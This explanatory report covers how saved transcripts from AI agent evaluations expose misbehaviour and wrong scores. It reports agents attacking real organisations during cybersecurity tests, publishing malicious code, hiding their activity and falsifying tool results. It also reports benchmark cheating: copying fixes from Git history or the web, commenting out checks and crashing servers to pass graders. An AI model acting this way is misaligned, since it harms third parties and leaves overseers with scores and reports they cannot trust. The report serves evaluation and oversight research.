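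AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or cheated. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when a model admitted to an action that met AISI's definition, it often said that the action was allowed. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect a genuine misunderstanding, so the figure is not a rate of lying. An admission also does not prove that the model thought the action was wrong when it took it, because the question suggests wrongdoing.

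A reasoning trace from the moment of the action is better evidence, though the traces often contained no mention of the cheating. In some traces, the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. The Decoder describes a trace in which GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether one route would break the rules, then took a different prohibited route. The trace is clear evidence that the model considered the first route and tried the second, but its doubts about the first are only indirect evidence that it understood the second was forbidden too.

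### AISI's incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces this to an evaluation of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed the agents open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people and organisations.

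Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. These shares are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would recur. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent.

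The most serious attempts failed. For example, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. The lack of harm is therefore evidence of those people's care, and is almost no evidence in the model's favour.

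The behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert, which came from general security monitoring not designed to watch evaluations. The team began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes of the alert and stopped all the runs within an hour. Over the following hours and days, it searched the transcripts of all the runs with automated scans, combined with manual analysis by experts. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans to monitor future ones as they run.

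The first of AISI's two main caveats is that, in a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, but the mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had the instructions they needed.

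The second caveat is that AISI does not know what the agents believed. According to its technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* cites a reasoning trace in which the agent judged that the code-hosting site GitHub was probably "genuinely real". It still appears to have concluded that the developers it was dealing with were part of the test. When someone publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In a person, this would suggest they knew they were doing wrong, but an agent that thought it was playing an attacker in an exercise might do the same.

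It is also unclear whether the agents broke a rule. AISI had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. After reading the prompt that AISI published, the security expert Schneier (2026) argues in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them. If he is right, an evaluator could not say that the agents had disobeyed an explicit instruction, although their actions were still out of scope and potentially harmful, and would count as cheating under AISI's definition.

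### What Anthropic and OpenAI re-examined

Anthropic began searching its old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything, so the incidents might never have been discovered without the transcripts.

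That count was incomplete. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic (2026) explains that the first review relied on an AI agent for the search and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One of the missing runs, in which Anthropic was testing an early Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, turned out to be a fourth incident.

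Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence that Anthropic has not missed many other serious incidents of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about forbidden actions inside a sealed test environment, because the first scan did not search for them.

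OpenAI gives less exact numbers. Its technical report describes extensive reviews of the reasoning, actions and final outputs in past training and evaluation runs, covering "millions of model rollouts". On 28 July, with the review still under way, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion, but had found a small number of cases in which models used publicly exposed credentials to get into accounts on other services.

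Neither company says how many past runs it could not examine. Anthropic writes that it "generally" stores the records of benchmark evaluations, which leaves room for exceptions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of the OpenAI incident, is more specific about what was missing. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the review. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared on an unsanctioned message board.

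Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and an unknown share ended early. METR estimates that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of what the agents did on the board during the week it studied most closely. Agents had falsified some tool results in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, though the falsifications METR saw were only small, obvious tests. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

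The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Evidence that an agent knew it was out of bounds

The OpenAI runs offer the clearest evidence that agents understood what was forbidden, because the instructions for each task told the agent to exploit its target through one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. METR used automated classifiers on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended. It saw no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned,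 "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. The samples are small compared with the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, so they cannot show that all of those agents understood it was out of scope.

Many of the agents on the message board probably had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The faulty tasks help explain why the agents looked for a way around the rules, but an agent with an impossible task can still know the rules. How far the agents succeeded depends on which goal a reviewer considers. They broke into Hugging Face, but in the period METR studied they never achieved their larger aim of finding a general way to fool the grader.

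In Anthropic's incidents, the limits were less clear. The prompts said there was no internet access, but did not list the systems in scope or restrict where Claude could look for the flag. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

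Experiments with the saved transcripts changed Anthropic's mind about why Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted it from points within the transcript after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the belief in a simulation had been its main reason for going ahead, weakening that belief should have had more effect.

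The researchers also showed individual tool results to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. This does not prove that the model knew the systems were real, and Anthropic's study of its internal activity found only weak evidence that its statements did not match its internal state. The model's stated belief that the environment was simulated also misled new monitors that Anthropic tested, which read the model's reasoning, accepted it, and missed the incident.

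Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed it was in scope because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the test network. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so it probably had not understood that the attack was forbidden. The label "knowingly attacked a real system" would be accurate, but could lead readers to think the model knew the attack was forbidden, which the evidence does not support.

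In a third incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after realising that its target was real. Anthropic's July account described this as encouraging. When researchers later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the decision to stop may have been chance. It takes repeated runs to show what an agent usually does, because a transcript records only one.

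These tests need a usable model as well as a detailed transcript. METR could not run them on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR therefore based its findings about what those agents understood on what the agents did and wrote at the time.

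## What transcripts revealed about published scores

Saved runs have shown agents passing tasks on several widely used benchmarks by finding leaked answers. Each such pass raises the published pass rate, even though the agent may not have been able to solve the task itself. A search that fails to find a leaked answer does not raise the score. Saved runs have also shown that some scores were too low because a faulty grader or a missing tool caused good work to fail.

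### Future fixes in the repository

SWE-bench takes its tasks from bugs that developers have already fixed, and gives the agent a copy of the project as it was before the fix. These projects use Git, a program that stores each change to the code as a "commit". Some of the test environments still contained commits made after the bug report, including the fix itself. An agent could list the later commits, open the one with the fix and copy the code.

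In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified caught agents searching this history, according to *AI models can cheat on evaluations* by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. The SWE-bench repository already hosted logs and trajectories for leaderboard entries, so others could go back and assess how much the loophole had affected the results. CAISI cites this case in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* to encourage other evaluators to share their transcripts.

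Saved submissions also allow a cruder check that needs no transcripts. SWE-bench (2025) compared the code changes in its saved submissions with the developers' own fixes, ignoring comments and extra files. The average Verified submission contained the official fix word for word on 6.7 percent of tasks, or about 34 of 500, and the highest normal rate was 13 percent. One submission from 2024 had a rate of 78.7 percent, far more than the share of tasks it had solved. Its file held 2,236 predictions instead of 500, and only 16 of the 500 that counted were exact matches. Most likely, someone uploaded the wrong file.

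An exact match between an agent's fix and the one in a later commit is weak evidence that the agent copied it. Two programmers can write the same one-line fix independently, and a model may reproduce a fix from its training data. An agent can also copy a fix and reword it, which a check for exact matches would miss. The transcript is better evidence because it shows whether the agent opened the later commit before writing its own change.

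To measure how much the leak raised scores, *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested eight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, before and after removing the later commits. No model scored higher afterward. The smallest reported drop, 2 points, is six tasks and could be chance, but if chance explained all the drops, some scores should have risen.

SWE-bench Pro had the same leak. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that the leak inflated the pass rates of affected models by up to 6.9 percent. They also tried to reproduce 66 published scores across several benchmarks with their own scaffold and fell clearly short on five, four of them on SWE-bench Pro. That would make sense if the leak had raised the published scores.

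Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own model, Composer 2.5, reported the largest score drops. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a stricter harness that removes the Git history and also blocks the internet, except for software downloads. The table compares the drops in that harness with those in *Claw-SWE-Bench*.

| Source | Benchmark | What the evaluator closed off | Model | Drop in pass rate |
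|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | SWE-bench Multilingual | Later commits | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.0 points |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | SWE-bench Multilingual | Later commits | Kimi 2.6 | 5.0 points |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | SWE-bench Multilingual | Later commits | Qwen 3.6-flash | 2.0 points |
| Jain | SWE-bench Multilingual | Git history and most of the internet | Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.1 points |
| Jain | SWE-bench Multilingual | Git history and most of the internet | Composer 2.5 | 7.5 points |
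| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Git history and most of the internet | Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.1 points |
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Git history and most of the internet | Composer 2.5 | 20.7 points |
| Jain | Both | Git history and most of the internet | Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 1 point |

Cursor has a commercial interest here, since Jain recommends private benchmarks and the company runs one. But its own model had the largest drop, which the company had little reason to invent.

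Drops of this size can change a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 was nearly 3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 in the ordinary harness and more than 4 points behind it in the strict one. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from about 15 points to 6 in the strict harness, so more than half of the apparent progress depended on access to the history and the web.

Cursor also used a language model to review 731 of Opus 4.8's SWE-bench Pro transcripts, without showing it which runs had passed. The reviewing model judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63 percent of the successful runs. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57 percent of all runs and in the Git history in 9 percent, so cleaning up the history alone would not have prevented most of this agent's retrievals.

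Copying affected the score much less than the 63 percent figure suggests, because an agent may copy a fix that it could have worked out itself. Opus 4.8 passed 87.1 percent of the tasks in the ordinary harness and copied the fix in 63 percent of those passes, which is about 55 percent of all tasks. If it could not have solved any of the copied tasks alone, it would have scored about 32 percent in the strict harness. It scored 73.0 percent, so it could apparently solve around three quarters of the tasks on which it had copied the fix. This estimate is rough, since the judge made some errors, results vary from run to run, and the strict harness may also have removed legitimate help. The transcripts show how often the agent copied, but estimating how much that changed the score required the rerun in the strict harness.

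Evaluators have dealt with the leak in several ways. In *SWE-bench Verified*, its description of how it runs the benchmark, the research group Epoch AI says it blocks network access and deletes all history after the original bug report. The agent can still read the earlier history. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) instead bans two Git commands that display past changes. Where a scaffold cannot disable them, the researchers search the transcript and count a pass as a failure if either command appears. This rule is easy to apply, but it would also fail an agent that only looked at how the code had developed before the bug, as many programmers would.

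### CAISI's search of its own logs

*Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes how CAISI looked for cheating in evaluations it had already run for other purposes. CAISI built a tool that uses language models to search transcripts, and people checked every successful case it reported. CAISI counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. Because this definition depends on the evaluator's intent, a run can count even if no instruction forbade the shortcut and the model did not recognize it as cheating.

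CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, in which the agent gets information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Type | Share of logs with a pass due to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | At least 0.3% |
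| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code online or through a package installer | Solution contamination | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks, or wrote code to suit the tests | Grader gaming | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the target server without using the intended vulnerability | Grader gaming | At least 4.8% |

CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit known software vulnerabilities. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to craft a request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The grader recorded a pass because it only checked whether the server was down. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail. It commented out the check so that it no longer ran, and submitted that.

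The rates are lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases. They are also averages over several models, so they can understate the effect on a single model's score. CAISI examined 2,490 SWE-bench runs, one for each of five models on each of 498 tasks. All five cases of writing code to suit the tests came from o4-mini. They make up 0.2 percent of all the runs but 1 percent of o4-mini's, which is enough to matter in a comparison with a model that scored one point lower. On CVE-Bench, the cheating was concentrated in a few of the 15 tasks, where several models found the same loopholes. The 4.8 percent rate therefore reflects those tasks more than any model's general tendency to cheat.

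CAISI did not find the Git problem at this scale. Claude Opus 4 looked at later commits in some runs, but CAISI found no run where it read the official fix for its own task. That fits the small effect on Opus 4.6 in Cursor's tests. Both are older models, and CAISI's result does not show how newer ones behave.

Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison guessed at Cybench flags on at least one task, and every guess was wrong. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the harness restores the tests before grading. As Kirgis and colleagues note, cheating that occurs almost entirely in failed runs is not a major reason to think a score is too high. For the same reason, AISI's attempted-cheating rates of 8 to 14 percent do not mean scores were inflated by that much.

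A later audit, *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (2026), found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4 percent. This looks more than ten times as high as CAISI's 0.3 percent, but the later audit divided by successful runs, while CAISI divided by all runs, including failures. To convert one into the other, a reader needs the pass rate:

cheating passes / all runs = (cheating passes / all passes) × pass rate

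If agents passed a quarter of CAISI's Cybench runs, 0.3 percent of all runs would be 1.2 percent of the successful ones. The remaining gap could come from different models, different rules on internet access or a better search. CAISI's rate is also imprecise because it rests on only four cases, three from GPT-5 and one from o3. The share of successful runs is more useful for judging how far to trust a pass, while the share of all runs shows how many percentage points of the score came from cheating.

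The audit also found faults in CAISI's set-up. CAISI's Cybench instructions did not forbid agents to look up flags or walkthroughs. One of its CVE-Bench rules was too broad because it barred agents from looking up any further details of the vulnerability, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had allowed internet access and other evaluators had not, so its scores and theirs came from agents working under different rules. CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts those evaluators had posted, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a setting.

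### Leaked answers on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

University researchers run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens of logs. The team shared all the logs and used language models to search those from four of the benchmarks.

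Some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, where many test sets are public, and copied the answer. Kirgis and colleagues say that agents noted in their reasoning that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems" before copying the answer. CAISI cites a similar finding by the company Scale AI that models' performance fell by about 15 percent after evaluators blocked access to Hugging Face. An agent that finds an answer this way has shown some skill at searching, but the method will not work on a user's new question, because the answer will not be in a test set.

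Kapoor and colleagues also excluded one scaffold from their analysis after automated log analysis revealed that test examples had leaked into it. The scaffold, used for the airline tasks in tau-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark described above, gave agents worked examples in the prompt. Because the scaffold supplied the leaked material, agents didn't need to look for answers, and a review limited to suspicious actions could have missed the problem. The team had already spent a significant sum on these runs when they found the leak.

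### Scores that were too low

The HAL logs also showed cases where a score understated an agent's ability. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but gave no answer because it was not sure the information was enough. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Someone who wants a cautious assistant may approve of that behaviour, and the failing score is weak evidence that the model can't find information on the web.

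Tool errors are a more common problem. Kirgis and colleagues, citing HAL and SWE-Bench Pro, report that these errors account for more than 50 percent of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. They also cite an Epoch AI analysis in which better scaffolds raised leading models' scores on SWE-bench by as much as 20 percent. Failed runs with tool errors would not necessarily have passed with working tools, since an agent may recover from an error and then fail because the task is too hard. As with copied fixes, rerunning the task with the fault removed is the best way to measure its effect.

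Grading errors are easier to correct, because evaluators can often grade the saved answers again without rerunning the agent. Kirgis and colleagues give two examples from late 2025. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, led to a 16 percent underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17 percent. These corrections are as large as many of the gaps between competing models. Faulty tasks can have an even bigger effect. When Kirgis and colleagues re-analyzed tau-bench, excluding the faulty tasks roughly doubled the average score.

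Evaluators can find some faulty tasks from scores alone. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task and found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4 percent of them. In more than a third of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working solutions.

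OpenAI picked these tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 percent, were faulty. The engineers used the repeated scores to decide which tasks to check, and identified the faults from the tests and descriptions. A reviewer would still need the transcripts to find out how many agents had written a working fix and failed anyway.

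SWE-bench Verified therefore had some errors that raised scores and others that lowered them. These may partly cancel out in an average, but they affect different agents. The leak raises the scores of models that copy fixes, while the tests lower the scores of models that write good fixes in unexpected ways. CAISI makes a related point about fairness, which is that loopholes in effect penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

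### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR could not reliably estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on its software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included hidden code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

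METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for these runs.

| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Long tasks strongly influence a time horizon because the estimate depends on how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

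Deciding how to score a cheating run is similar to deciding how to score a refusal. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task properly. Cursor's results suggest that this is often wrong, since Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of the tasks on which it had copied a fix. If GPT-5.6 Sol is similar, 11.3 hours underestimates its ability. Counting the run as a success assumes that the model could have solved the task every time, which is even less plausible for the longest tasks. Leaving the runs out is reasonable only if the tasks on which the model cheated were otherwise typical.

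METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, relying instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Either of the other rules would place it far higher.

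Without a record of the runs, METR would have had only the grader's results, which count undetected cheating as success. It would have published a figure above 270 hours, or discarded it as implausible without knowing why it was so high. METR could not determine from the transcripts what the model would have scored without cheating, but it could see that the grader's number was unusable. METR had access to the model's full reasoning, which outsiders usually don't get. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response.

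METR also warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Jain found the same at Cursor, where attempts to cheat increased when the instructions told the model to work without stopping. Like a pass rate, a cheating rate therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up.

### Are transcripts necessary?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that no agent evaluation is credible without log analysis. People who use a score to decide whether to release or buy an agent must infer that the score reflects the agent's ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will use it safely. A pass or fail can't confirm any of these inferences. Kirgis and colleagues call logs necessary but not sufficient. Some of them work for organisations that make log analysis tools, including Transluce, Apollo Research and Meridian Labs, so they have an interest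 in the conclusion, but the cases they rely on come from many different evaluators.

Critics could argue that evaluators should just build better benchmarks, since many of the faults described here have simple remedies. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline and limits its cybersecurity evaluations to software installation and a list of approved sites. On SWE-bench Verified, restoring the tests before grading defeated every attempt to edit them. Evaluators can also find some leaks without transcripts, as *Claw-SWE-Bench* did by inspecting the test environments. A benchmark can even be designed so that its scores reveal cheating. CAISI cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who made impossible versions of common benchmarks, which an agent can pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

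These examples show that evaluators can find some faults without reading transcripts, but not that careful design is enough. Kirgis and colleagues respond that nobody can foresee every shortcut, and the history of the Git leak supports them. The code that prepared the SWE-bench Multilingual environments deleted later commits from Python projects. For projects in other languages, it removed only the link to the online repository, which left the later commits in the local history. SWE-bench corrected its own environments and cleaned them up further in early 2026, but Cursor was still using copies made before the correction.

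Some clues are even harder to anticipate. In one of Cursor's runs, the agent tried to reproduce a bug in the program jq, using the copy already installed on the test machine. That copy already included the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution. A designer who had carefully checked the project's files could easily have overlooked the installed program.

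A benchmark that works for one model can also fail for the next. On SWE-bench Pro, the same leaks raised Opus 4.6's score by less than a point and Opus 4.8's by 14 points. An evaluator who had tested the environment with the older model could reasonably have thought that the leaks hardly mattered. This is the best argument for reading transcripts every time a new model is tested, however good the benchmark was at release.

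Blocking all internet access also blocks legitimate uses. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, which banned web access, acknowledges that some bug reports contain links the agent then can't open. CAISI found that agents on cybersecurity tasks used the internet for legitimate purposes, such as reading documentation or looking up the factors of large numbers. It chose which sites to allow after checking its transcripts for how agents had used the internet.

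Another objection is that the shortcuts are real but not a problem, because reaching the right result by an unexpected route is a sign of ability, and evaluators have no business prescribing the route. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case that supports this view. An agent had to repair a security flaw in bluemonday, a program that removes dangerous code from web pages. The description suggested that the flaw was a regression, meaning a later change had broken something that used to work. The agent searched the Git history for the relevant issue number and read the commit it found. The paper calls this a perfectly reasonable strategy that a human developer would also use, and blames the benchmark for leaving the answer in the history.

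Kirgis and colleagues object that this confuses deployment with evaluation, which has to predict results elsewhere. How much a shortcut counts against an agent's score depends on where someone plans to use it. Opus 4.8's 87.1 percent may be the better guide for a company that maintains old versions of public software and wants an agent to find existing fixes online. A company with private code and new bugs has no existing fixes to find, so 73.0 percent is likely to be closer. Both companies care only about outcomes, but they need to know how the agent got its passes to choose between the two scores.

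A pass can also be a poor measure of the outcome itself. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, project maintainers reviewed code changes from saved runs by five models. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the passing solutions, often over readability or the project's own standards. This is good evidence against relying on the score but weaker evidence for saving transcripts, because the maintainers judged the submitted code and did not need to know how the agent had written it. Better graders could catch more of these faults.

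The case for transcripts is stronger when an agent does harm during a run. Kirgis and colleagues compare an agent that fails because of a small typing error with one that fails by deleting a branch of a project's code, although both score zero. In the HAL logs, agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. Evaluators should add checks for deleted branches or wrong cards once they know about the problem, but someone first has to discover that agents do these things.

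## How reviewers draw findings from thousands of transcripts

An evaluator can read a few dozen transcripts closely, but one evaluation may produce thousands, each with hundreds of messages. Reviewers therefore read a sample, define what they are looking for, and leave most of the labelling to software or a language model. Dubois and colleagues, a group led by the UK AI Security Institute, describe this work as a seven-step procedure. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, by CAISI, explains that CAISI contributed practices from its own search for cheating. Much of the advice comes from informal experience, and Dubois and colleagues say researchers still need to test which methods work best.

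### From a claim to a rubric

Reviewers should choose the claim before labelling transcripts, because it determines which labelling mistakes matter. In the safety reviews discussed above, a missed case matters more than a false alarm. If the claim is that agents succeed more often when they write tests, both kinds of mistake matter, since either can distort the comparison.

The reviewers then check that the record contains the data needed to test the claim. To link a behaviour to success, for example, they need the score of every run. They also have to decide how to handle broken runs. Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs in their worked example, which is convenient but can bias the findings. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 21 combinations of model and scaffold on 240 command-line tasks. Of the 5,040 runs in a full set, 1,197 ended abnormally or never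 finished. The team kept the 89 tasks with the most complete sets of runs, 1,794 runs in all, so its findings may not hold for tasks that often crash or time out.

The next step is to read transcripts, which Dubois and colleagues warn people are often tempted to skip. A random sample gives a fair picture of ordinary runs. To find problems, Dubois and colleagues suggest adding runs that passed in suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly reached a limit, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Reading the start and end of a transcript, or five messages on either side of an event, is often enough. Reviewers can form hypotheses at this stage, but they can't estimate how common a behaviour is from transcripts picked for being unusual.

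A rubric turns a broad question into conditions that another person could apply. Kirgis and colleagues asked whether customers could talk a service agent into breaking company policy. Their rubric counts a run only if a clear policy forbids what the customer wants, the customer presses for it anyway, and the agent then does it or commits to doing it. An agent that cancels the wrong booking by mistake also breaks policy, but the customer did not persuade it to, so the run does not count.

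Keyword search is enough for text that the environment produces, such as "command not found". It works poorly on what agents write, as in the searches for refusals described above, because models phrase the same thing in many ways. LLM judges handle varied wording better, but some start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and some report content that isn't there. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to mark clearly where the transcript begins and ends, to ask for an explanation before the label, and to make the judge cite the relevant messages. An "other" category can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to put in the rubric.

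CAISI (2025) used three judges in its search for cheating. Each received a rubric with examples of what to include and exclude, the transcript, the original score, and information about the intended solution, such as the official fix for a bug. The judges rated their confidence in each finding from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported those that averaged at least 5. The intended solution shows what the task was meant to require, which can help a judge tell a shortcut from a clever answer. Seeing the original score may sway the judge, however, and Cursor withheld it when it had a model review Opus 4.8's transcripts.

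### Testing the judge

Before using a judge's labels, reviewers compare some of them with labels from people. This comparison measures precision, the share of the judge's flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that it flags. The people should label the transcripts before seeing the judge's answers, and their sample has to include transcripts the judge did not flag, or they cannot measure what it missed.

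A judge can do well on this test even if its rubric is incomplete. Dubois and colleagues used a judge to detect refusals in 400 transcripts labelled by a researcher, and it scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. While reviewing these results, they noticed agents that abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, and widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include them. They then tested the new rubric on the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing on transcripts that played no part in refining the rubric, because a rubric revised to fix known errors will tend to do better on those cases than on new ones.

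Agreement between AI judges is weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement with people. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same label to 93.6 percent of runs. People also labelled 31 runs, most of them difficult. In 23 of these, the human label was clear and the two judges agreed with each other, but their label matched the human one in only 18. The judges were probably more accurate across all runs, which were easier on average. Still, models from two companies gave the same wrong label to five runs, and a rule that accepted any label they agreed on would have accepted all five errors.

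A judge's accuracy also depends on the question. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators on narrower checks, such as whether the agent had left its environment intact. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action across a long log.

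A judge's accuracy can also vary from one set of transcripts to another. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with memory, tested one judge on several data sets. For the same type of label, its precision was 1.00 on one data set and 0.56 on another, where it mistook ordinary professional work for violations. Evaluators who use a published judge therefore need to test it again on their own transcripts.

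### Faulty tasks in tau-bench

Kirgis and colleagues followed this procedure when they re-analysed tau-bench's airline tasks, which require the agent to follow a written policy. They had runs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5 percent of the time, and tasks that more capable models failed more often than less capable ones, which would be odd if the task were sound.

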